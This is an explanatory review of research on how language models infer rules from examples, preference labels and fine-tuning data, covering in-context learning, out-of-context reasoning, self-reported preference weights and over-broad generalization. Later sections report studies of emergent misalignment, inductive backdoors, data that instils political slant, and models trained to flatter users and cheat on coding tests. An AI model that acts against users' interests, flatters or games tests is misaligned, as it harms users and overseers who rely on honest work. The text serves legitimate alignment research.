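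Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, because a Bayesian who knew the list of training tasks would use it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it with a simplicity prior over strategies. In their model, the log-odds that a network uses stored tasks instead of the general method are

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

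N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much storing the tasks lowers the training error, and ΔK is how much more complex that strategy is, after an adjustment fitted to the network. As in the bit counts for the labeller's 1,000 pairs, the list of stored tasks grows with every task, while the general method stays the same length.

Early in training, N is small, so complexity matters more than error and the network uses the simpler, general method. Later, the lower error from using stored tasks can outweigh the added complexity, so the network goes back to them and gets worse at new tasks. Increasing the number of tasks delays this change more than proportionally. Wider networks penalize complexity less and store more. With three fitted numbers for each kind of task, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs in three settings, including ones not used for the fit.

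Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. They found that networks slowly drifted towards using stored tasks even when there were many of them, so the threshold may partly reflect how long the networks trained. But the formula implies that networks may never switch if there are so many tasks that both strategies give nearly the same predictions. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found the same dependence on diversity in a simpler model. With 10 training tasks, the error on new tasks rose during training, and with 100 it fell steadily.

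Size seems to have opposite effects in these experiments. Larger language models followed rules more, while wider small networks relied more on stored information. But the kind of storage differs, because Chan and colleagues tested for copying from the prompt and Wurgaft and colleagues measured reliance on tasks from training. Language models also train on far more varied data than any of these small networks.

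### Sudden changes during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of open models saved during training and found that the models switched suddenly between copying and inference, in both directions. One prompt gives the answers to 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, which are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. On prompts like this, a 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

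Another of their tests concerns the truth rule. The examples in the prompt are obviously true or obviously false statements, labelled accordingly. The test statements are common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Both "is true" and "sounds true" fit the examples, and the models switched between the two during training. If a labeller gave a model only easy examples, both rules would fit those too.

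The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, and a single further training step barely changed their answers, so neither general noise nor random variation between training steps explains the jumps. Wen and colleagues conjecture that simple circuits compete with general ones for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which prevail. Larger models inferred the task more often, and their jumps occurred mainly on harder prompts. A model that did well on one dataset often did badly on another that tested the same distinction. One good result from one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that it generally infers rules from examples.

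### Correct answers and stated rules

A model may also reach the right answer without having found the rule. *MIRAGE* (2024) found that language models needed fewer examples to answer a new case correctly than to state the rule behind it, and that they relied on examples close to the new case. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used visual puzzles to examine this gap in detail in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

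Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for both the final grid and the rule in words. In the text version, digits from 0 to 9 stand for the colours. People had solved the same puzzles as pictures in an earlier study and had written down their rules when they got the grid right.

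The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and wrong. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle was designed around, an unintended rule fits every demonstration in some other way, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. When four of the researchers sorted a sample independently, any two of them agreed on about 85% of the rules.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid in the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude looked for the least frequent colours and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to be correct.

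The table shows results for text puzzles when the models could also run Python code. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
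| People (pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The model o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. For people the figure was 7%, or 9% excluding the rules that nobody could classify.

More than half of o3's incorrect grids came with an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations. Together, the figures for correct and incorrect grids imply that o3 produced the correct grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Many of the unintended rules gave a different answer from the intended rule on the test grid.

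Some of o3's rules only listed the result for each demonstration. In one puzzle about completing a shape, a grey template shows the finished shape. o3 missed the connection and instead identified each demonstration by its number of coloured cells and gave a separate result for each. Such a list can be accurate for every demonstration but get a new grid right only by coincidence. Beger and colleagues describe this as a recurring failure but don't count how often it occurred.

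A model may not have used the rule it states, but in over 90% of the puzzles examined, the grid matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models worked. However, when the models solved 48 of the puzzles three times, they gave the same type of rule all three times in only about 55% of cases.

The comparison with people is also not quite fair. "Take the colour with the second-lowest number" is a short rule for a solver that reads digits, but it hardly occurs to someone looking at colours. When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. So in many cases it had found the rule but failed to apply it, often because it misread the picture.

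Newer models solve far more of these puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These scores count only correct grids, so they don't measure whether the newer models' rules are closer to the intended ones. Beger and colleagues found signs that the rules of GPT-5.2, an intermediate model, might not be. When they replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles unchanged, the model's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC set and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

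### Inferring what a person wants

Preferences are harder to test this way because researchers rarely know a real person's criterion, so most of the evidence comes from simulated people. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) introduces a task in which a simulated traveller chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. Hidden weights on departure time, duration, stops and price determine every choice. The model recommends a flight, sees which one the traveller wanted, and tries again with three new flights.

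Without special training, models do badly at this. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, an early version of the study, found that Google's Gemma 2 models performed the same however many of the traveller's choices they saw, so they were apparently learning nothing from these labels. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

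*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a Gemma 2 model with an ideal Bayesian assistant. The original model agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations at about the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on the flights travellers wanted agreed 69% of the time, and a version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, agreed 84% of the time. These figures measure how well the models use the evidence, not how often they recommend the flight the traveller wants. Each traveller had different preference weights, so the training had to teach a way of inferring a criterion rather than any particular criterion.

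Probes found information about the traveller's weights in both trained versions. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best recommendation from the information in the version trained on true choices, they found that the model had not used all of it. Transferring internal states from the better version improved this version's recommendations, but not to the better version's level.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) tested language models on simulated viewers with hidden weights on eight film attributes. The model chooses ten pairs of films, asks which film in each pair the viewer prefers, and then recommends one of 40 other films. A score of 0 means it picked the viewer's favourite, and random guessing would score 0.5. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.10 after training on the questions and estimates of a Bayesian program, compared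 with 0.50 before this training. The best language model previously reported on the task scored 0.16.

Ten answers are too few to determine the viewer's exact rule. Each of the eight weights has ten possible values, which makes 100 million combinations, and ten yes-or-no answers can sort them into at most 1,024 groups. The model can still recommend well because many sets of weights favour the same films. Training it to write down its estimate of the weights also helped. Versions that learned only which questions to ask and which film to name gathered useful answers but used them poorly. Li and colleagues found that the skill did not carry over to a different kind of task, but Qiu and colleagues report that their training helped in new domains.

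There is little direct evidence on how much each extra label helps. The flight and film results use different measures, so they can't be combined into a curve of accuracy against the number of labels. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) suggests that the gains may stop early. In that study, a language model turned between 10 and 50 preference pairs into written instructions for another model, and using more than 20 pairs brought no reliable improvement. The study measured how often a judge model preferred the resulting replies to those of a model trained directly on preference pairs, so it doesn't show whether the instructions captured the labellers' rule. Its pairs also came from existing preference datasets, whereas researchers had built a compact rule into the flight and film tasks.

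## Inferring a rule from separate training examples

A model can compare several of a labeller's preference pairs when they are all in its prompt, but in training it usually processes each pair separately. Each pair changes the weights slightly, and no single pair shows whether the labeller cares about truth or length. If the model learns a rule, it does so through the combined effect of many small changes.

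Researchers study this as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or the reply. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born. The model presumably combines two facts as it computes the answer. In the inductive form, a model uses many training examples to infer something they don't state. Evans suggests that part of this reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. This suggestion fits the earlier bit counts.

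In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) define inductive out-of-context reasoning using a hidden value z that determines both the training documents and a set of test questions. The questions differ in form from the training documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The prompt contains none of the training documents. With preference labels, z would be the rule behind the labels, and a test question might ask the model to state it.

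### Five hidden facts

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (trained the finished models further on new data) and tested them on five tasks. These were OpenAI's main models at the time. Each task had a different kind of hidden fact.

| Task | Hidden fact | One training example | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
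| Coins | One coin lands heads 80% of the time | One flip: heads | Is this coin more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f(x) is x/3, rounded down | f(19) = 6 | What is the definition of f? |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs follow either x − 1 or 3x | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Which functions produce the outputs? |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

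The locations task replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with code names. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just pick a nearby one, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 km. Afterwards, with no distances in the prompt, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the four alternatives came from neighbouring countries, which required combining the inferred city with facts from pretraining.

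A model might answer "Paris" for any code name because Paris is famous. Treutlein and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model gave each correct answer when asked about a different name. In the functions task, a model that ignored the name but always gave one of the 19 function definitions would score 1 in 19 on this check, or about 5%. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they instead compared the model with an untrained one. The trained models beat these baselines across all five tasks.

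The functions task comes closest to testing whether a model learns a rule or memorizes answers. Each example showed one input and one output of a function with a random name. The inputs ran from −99 to 98, and GPT-3.5 saw each combination of function and input about 13 times, so it could have fitted the examples perfectly by memorizing 3,762 answers. Yet the model could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, including some with large constants, such as x + 883, which are less common in pretraining text. It could also work out the input from the output, although the training examples always gave the input first. It was much worse at applying one learned function to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6%.

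In the coins task, each training example showed only one flip, so the model had to combine evidence from many examples. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% confidence. When asked which of the two a coin was, all the models favoured 80%, but those trained on an 80% coin favoured it strongly enough for the researchers to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models also exaggerated the bias, giving heads a probability of over 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. A learner that did the same with preference labels would underestimate how often the labeller makes mistakes.

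### Where the inference failed

Very similar functions gave very different results. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5. It often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it may have learned the kind of function without being able to state the constant. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference. In the mixture task, where the functions had no names, the models reproduced the training outputs almost perfectly. But they did poorly, though better than the baseline, at picking the two functions from a list of five.

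A third failure shows the influence of pretraining. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 concluded it was Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only large, well-known cities in the main experiment, so the 56% figure applies to cities the model was already inclined to name. A simplicity prior shaped by pretraining would produce this mistake, because a famous city takes fewer bits to name than an obscure one. A model trained on preference labels could make the same mistake by learning a familiar rule close to the labeller's real one.

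### The same examples in a prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Performance was worse on all five tasks. For locations, coins and parity, it was no better than the baseline. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

The comparison was uneven, because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples and the researchers had chosen the tasks to demonstrate learning in the weights. They also did not let the model reason in writing about the examples. But the result helps to rule out the explanation that the fine-tuned models succeeded by recalling stored examples when questioned and working out the answer then. If GPT-3.5 could not find the hidden fact with 200 examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to have found it by recalling them, so the inference probably happened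 during training.

Learning in the weights does not always have this advantage. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used a model with the entire training dataset in its prompt as the standard to match. A model that had learned the same facts in training matched it on some tests, such as syllogisms, once it had learned to reason in writing before answering. The two results are compatible because these tests involve combining a few stated facts, while the 2024 tasks involve finding a pattern in thousands of observations.

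Other follow-up studies have had mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed them samples of one chatbot's replies and asked for its name. GPT-4o could identify the chatbot that always answers in German, but not the one that answers only "yes" or "no", always wrongly, or the one that uses words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of them. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested whether models could conclude that a < c after seeing a < b and b < c only in training. The models mostly did better than chance on this and similar relations, but not consistently.

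Models can also connect things that are unrelated. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied five language models and found that the same mechanism produces valid inferences when two associated concepts are causally related and false ones when they are not. In the labeller's pairs, truth and length usually occur together, so a model that learns this way could easily treat length as a reason for the labels.

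### Tendencies learned from examples

Preference labels can also teach a broad tendency. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models can describe tendencies that their training examples demonstrate but never mention. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one. When asked whether it preferred risk or safety, and how it thought it had been fine-tuned, all of its answers reflected the new tendency. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure in 85% of answers. Other models learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. They gave the right kind of answer to questions about that word 66% of the time for one word and 56%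 for another.

These self-descriptions may have a simple cause. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model from Google on the risk, locations and functions tasks. When they trained only one layer, the fine-tuning mostly pushed the model's hidden states in a single direction. For a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Training such a push directly, without the usual fine-tuning, also produced correct answers to the test questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks, so training only has to find the direction that leads to it.

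On this account, the labels selected a rule that the pretrained model could already represent compactly. The account also weakens the evidence for self-knowledge, because a push towards "risk" would affect the model's choices and its answers to questions about itself in the same way, even if the model had no information about its own choices. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and that adding one did little to produce self-descriptions in the other domain.

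Whether a model learns the rule also depends on how much of the network is trained. On the functions and locations tasks, Wang and colleagues' model almost completely failed the test questions when they trained every layer, but did much better when they trained a single well-chosen layer. They think training only one layer made the model less likely to overfit.

### Weights behind an imaginary person's choices

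The most direct test with preferences is the experiment that Atkinson and colleagues later replicated, with random weights that a push towards one familiar concept could hardly produce. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent made one type of decision, so Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's five weights were random numbers between −100 and 100, and the agent always chose the option with the higher score:

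score = Σ wᵢ × (value of attribute i, rescaled to its range), summed over the five attributes

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +100 for quiet and −60 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these. The first is quieter by 0.3 of the range and larger by 0.6 of the range. Its score minus the second's is 100 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.6 = −6, so Macbeth picks the second. The training data contained 50 choices like this per agent, 5,000 in total, but none of the weights.

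Plunkett and colleagues used 50 new choices per agent to estimate the weights the models were following. They also averaged ten reports per agent, each from a separate conversation.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights and the weights behind new choices | .84 | .87 |
| Weights behind new choices and the model's reports | .54 | .50 |
| Weights behind new choices and an untrained model's reports | .10 | −.01 |
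| Weights behind new choices and reports, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |

The models followed the hidden weights closely but reported them only moderately well. A correlation of .54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights behind the choices. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was almost no help, as the untrained models' scores show.

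To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights of 50 agents and tested them on the other 50. The reports improved even though no example had stated the test agents' weights, so the models must have learned to make better use of information they already had from the choices. The training also helped with 100 new agents whose preferences the models had to imagine. For these agents, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

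A lookup table of the 5,000 training answers could not produce these results. It would have no answer for a new pair of condos, so its choices would be random, and weights estimated from them would be unrelated to the hidden ones. A model that copied the answer from the most similar stored pair could get many new choices right, so the correlations of .84 and .87 do not rule it out. The models' reports of their weights are stronger evidence, because copying an answer provides a choice but not a weight. The models also reported these weights without any of their choices in the prompt. To get the weights from stored cases alone, they would have had to recall many choices for an agent and fit five numbers to them before writing anything.

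The rule was also only a little shorter than the list of choices. Five whole numbers between −100 and 100 take about 38 bits to state, while 50 choices take 50 bits. But all 100 agents decide by a weighted sum, so the model has to learn the form of the rule only once.

### What five weights leave untested

Real preference labels are harder to learn from. Plunkett and colleagues' models were given the five relevant attributes by name, with a value for each, whereas a reward model is given two pieces of text and has to infer that truth, length or tone might matter. Reporting was also easier for Plunkett and colleagues' models, because the question listed the attributes and the model only had to supply numbers. Someone asking a model for the labeller's rule would want it to name the attribute as well.

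The imaginary agents applied their rules without error, and the rules contained no exceptions or conditions. For example, Macbeth could not care about quiet only in condos near the city centre. When a rule is a plain weighted sum, a learner can work out much of it by checking, for each attribute separately, whether the chosen option tends to have more of it. That method would fail if the value of one attribute depended on another.

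The design also leaves little room for shortcuts, because Atkinson and colleagues drew every attribute value at random in their replication, so no attribute could stand in for another across many cases. By contrast, the truthful reply is longer in 90% of the labeller's 1,000 pairs, so length could often stand in for truthfulness. The experiments with hidden weights therefore show that a model can learn a compact rule from separate choices when the data clearly favour one, but they do not test which rule it would learn if two fitted almost equally well.

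### Using, representing and stating a rule

A model uses a rule if its choices in new cases follow it. It represents the rule if its internal states hold the relevant information in a form that other computations can draw on, and it states the rule if it can put the rule into words. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. In the mixture task, for example, GPT-3.5 used two functions almost perfectly but could rarely identify them.

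The replication by Atkinson and colleagues suggests a reason. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier ones have computed. The researchers compared two versions of their 32-billion-parameter model, one from before its reports became accurate and one from after, by removing the fine-tuned changes layer by layer. The version with accurate reports responded to removals five to six layers earlier in the stack than the other version did. Accurate reports may therefore require the preferences to be available early enough for the model's existing machinery to put them into words.

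One experiment used a model with 14 billion parameters that, after ordinary fine-tuning, could not accurately report the weights it applied when choosing. Fine-tuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate, and it still chose well. Training only the later layers did not help. Two models can therefore follow the same rule equally well but differ in whether they can state it, depending on where the rule is located in the network.

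Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether models used the same stored preferences to choose and to report. They ranked the fine-tuned components by their importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than models that did not. This is good evidence of a shared source, but it comes from comparing groups, so it can't establish that a particular model's reports are accurate. It also remains unexplained why models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with reports that tended to contradict their choices, and why a second family of models did not show the delay between choosing well and reporting well.

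A model may also represent a rule without being able to use it fully. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), even advanced models that reason in writing could not completely solve a task that required applying a structure they had inferred from the prompt.

Accurate reports don't necessarily involve introspection. Plunkett and colleagues leave this open, because fine-tuning on choices might also have taught the models to give matching reports without inspecting their own decisions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. They also re-examined other experiments in which models seemed to report their internal states, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input performed as well as the models. Whether the models introspect matters more for claims about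 self-awareness than for claims about rule learning. Even if the model retrieved a stored description of Macbeth's weights, that description must have come from training on Macbeth's choices, because the weights appeared nowhere else.

### The reasons a model gives

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' stated and actual reasons for preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into them. Four families of models chose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. The models also named the attribute that mattered most to the choice. Freedman and Toni fitted a weighted sum to each model's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues had done, to identify the attribute that contributed most to each choice.

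The weighted sums predicted 80% of new choices, so the models' choices were fairly systematic. But the attribute a model named matched the one identified from its choices only 61% of the time. This share ranged from 37% to 85% depending on the model, its settings and the subject.

Some of these mismatches are reasonable answers, because two attributes can contribute almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, the model's answer disagreed with the inferred attribute 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border.

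For 314 mismatches, Freedman and Toni then removed one attribute at a time from the description of the options. Removing the attribute inferred from past choices changed the model's decision in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The weighted sum was therefore the better guide to what drove the choices, although the stated reason often had some influence too. Wojtowicz and colleagues pair each dimension described in words with a direction in the preference model's internal representation, which makes it possible to describe what the model has inferred without relying on its stated reasons.

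Models' self-reports are even less accurate on broader questions about behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. On average, the predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at only .04, rising to .24 when the models could see the exact test questions. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour better, at .28, and other models' answers about themselves did better still, at .35. The largest models were no better at identifying what was specific to them.

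Plunkett and colleagues used random weights, which rules out generic answers of this kind. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but the improvement did not transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour being predicted. Plunkett and colleagues' training did carry over to new agents and new types of choice, but in every test the models still had to report five weights for five named attributes.

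## How broadly the inferred rule is applied

Labels also don't settle how broadly a rule applies. Someone who picks the more formal of two business letters a hundred times may or may not want a formal birthday card. This question did not arise in the experiments with hidden weights, because each imaginary agent made only one type of decision. Ordinary training data rarely shows where a rule stops applying, and a model may apply it far more widely than the people who wrote the data intended.

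### Old bird names and Israeli dishes

Betley, Cocola and colleagues described several such cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* in December 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model gives a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. Afterwards the model behaved as if it were in the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds. It said there were 38 US states, which was true from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

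In another experiment, the model learned to name only Israeli dishes when users asked for a dish. It then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The training had strengthened features related to Israel in general, but not features for Israeli food. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

They call this weird generalization and treat an earlier finding, emergent misalignment, as one instance of it. In that work, models fine-tuned to write insecure code became more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The training examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the wider rule "act against the user's interests", and the models partly adopted the wider one.

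Plain yes-or-no labels can have the same effect. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a classifier that was trained on labels for the question "Is this a cyber attack?" and began to flag chemical harms and misinformation as well.

### Two rules that fit equally well

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H)

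Here D is the set of training examples and H is a hypothesis about how the assistant behaves. Three hypotheses matter:

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of the 208 bird names | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| A modern assistant | Almost zero | High |
| A 19th-century speaker on every subject | High | Low |
| A 19th-century speaker about birds, a modern one otherwise | Equally high | Lower still |

Suppose a modern assistant would give an outdated name one time in ten, which is generous. The chance of 208 outdated names in a row is then 10^(−208), which rules out the first hypothesis however high its prior. For the other two, the likelihoods cancel:

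P(wide | D) / P(narrow | D) = P(wide) / P(narrow)

More bird names would not change this ratio. A simplicity prior favours the wide hypothesis only if the narrow one takes more bits to describe.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the narrow hypothesis takes more bits because of what the model learned in pretraining. This needs explaining because GPT-4.1 already behaves like a modern assistant, so changing only its answers about birds looks like the smaller change. But the pretraining data include many texts by 19th-century speakers, and none by a person who belongs to the 19th century only when naming birds. The model therefore already has a representation of the wide hypothesis, and such a short fine-tuning run probably can't build many new representations. Betley and colleagues also cite a study of harmful medical advice, in which confining the bad behaviour to medicine took larger weight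 changes than letting it spread, for the same fit to the training data.

Betley and colleagues call this explanation post hoc and distinguish it from predicting a result in advance. Nobody measured the prior separately. If the model had kept giving modern answers on every subject except birds, the same formula, with a prior that favoured the narrow hypothesis, could have explained that too.

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that the prior matters. They ran the same insecure-code fine-tuning on versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and some versions became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. Since the fine-tuning data were the same, the difference must come from the model's state before fine-tuning. But the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on, which doesn't look like a stable preference that the model learned from its pretraining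 data.

### Economics answers with a political slant

Data that looks less suspicious than the bird names can have similar effects. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all dry, academic and factually defensible. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, and a language model then judged the political lean of each fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects.

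Training on the right-leaning set moved answers about subjects such as criminal justice and the environment to the right, and training on the left-leaning set moved them to the left by a similar amount. Even answers about holidays and food shifted. When Graham and colleagues asked the model trained on the right-leaning set open-ended questions about its views on particular groups of people, 28% of its answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's.

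Several controls help to rule out other explanations:

- Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, so the training had not simply disturbed everything the model wrote.
- The pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. On an existing opinion survey the shifts went in the expected directions but were small.
- Scores on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.
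- A smaller model from Google, Gemma-3, shifted in the same directions, but less.

The model trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original. Part of the right-trained model's shift may therefore come from the subject of economics, or from what counts as balance, rather than the slant. The gap between the left-trained and right-trained models is better evidence of the slant's effect than either model's distance from the original.

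Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This produced most of the shift on economics questions but usually much less of it on other subjects. Fine-tuning used 200 examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from updating the weights and how much from using more examples.

A further test mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The right-trained model then shifted significantly in only 2 of 10 subject areas, while the left-trained model still shifted in all 10, but about half as much as before. On the Bayesian account, ordinary data should limit the spread to other subjects because a helpful reply on another topic is more likely under the narrow hypothesis than the wide one. But most of these replies probably had little to do with politics, so they would be weak evidence.

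### How the effect fades

Measurements show that a model's new behaviour weakens gradually outside the training domain, whereas a model that fully adopted one of the two hypotheses would show it either everywhere or only in that domain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and scored the harmfulness of their answers to 822 prompts from real users. They had already measured each prompt's distance from the training prompts in the original model's hidden states. More distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

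Two other studies also link misalignment to the similarity between training and test prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that overlap between the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt helps explain where misalignment appears. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misalignment appears more readily when the prompts have a similar structure.

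The format of the training data matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues found that harmful data written as advice caused significantly more misalignment than the same content written as computer code. They conclude that these models have not acquired the general "evil persona" that some researchers had proposed. In models that they only instructed to be evil, misalignment did not consistently decline with distance.

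This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but a Bayesian learner could produce the same decline if it spread its belief over rules of different widths. Suppose it assigns 20% probability to a rule of giving 19th-century answers only about birds, 30% to doing so about all animals, and 50% to doing so about everything. It would then give 19th-century answers to every question about birds, 80% of questions about other animals and 50% of questions about politics. Questions further from birds get 19th-century answers less often because fewer candidate rules cover them.

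Surface features can also mislead researchers who measure how broadly a model applies a rule. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then found that about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

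### The context in which a model learns

A model can also tie a behaviour to the instructions it was following in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two models four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They made 120 fine-tuned models by training each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Some prompts gave the model a character to play. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt shifted the model's hidden states from those under its default settings.

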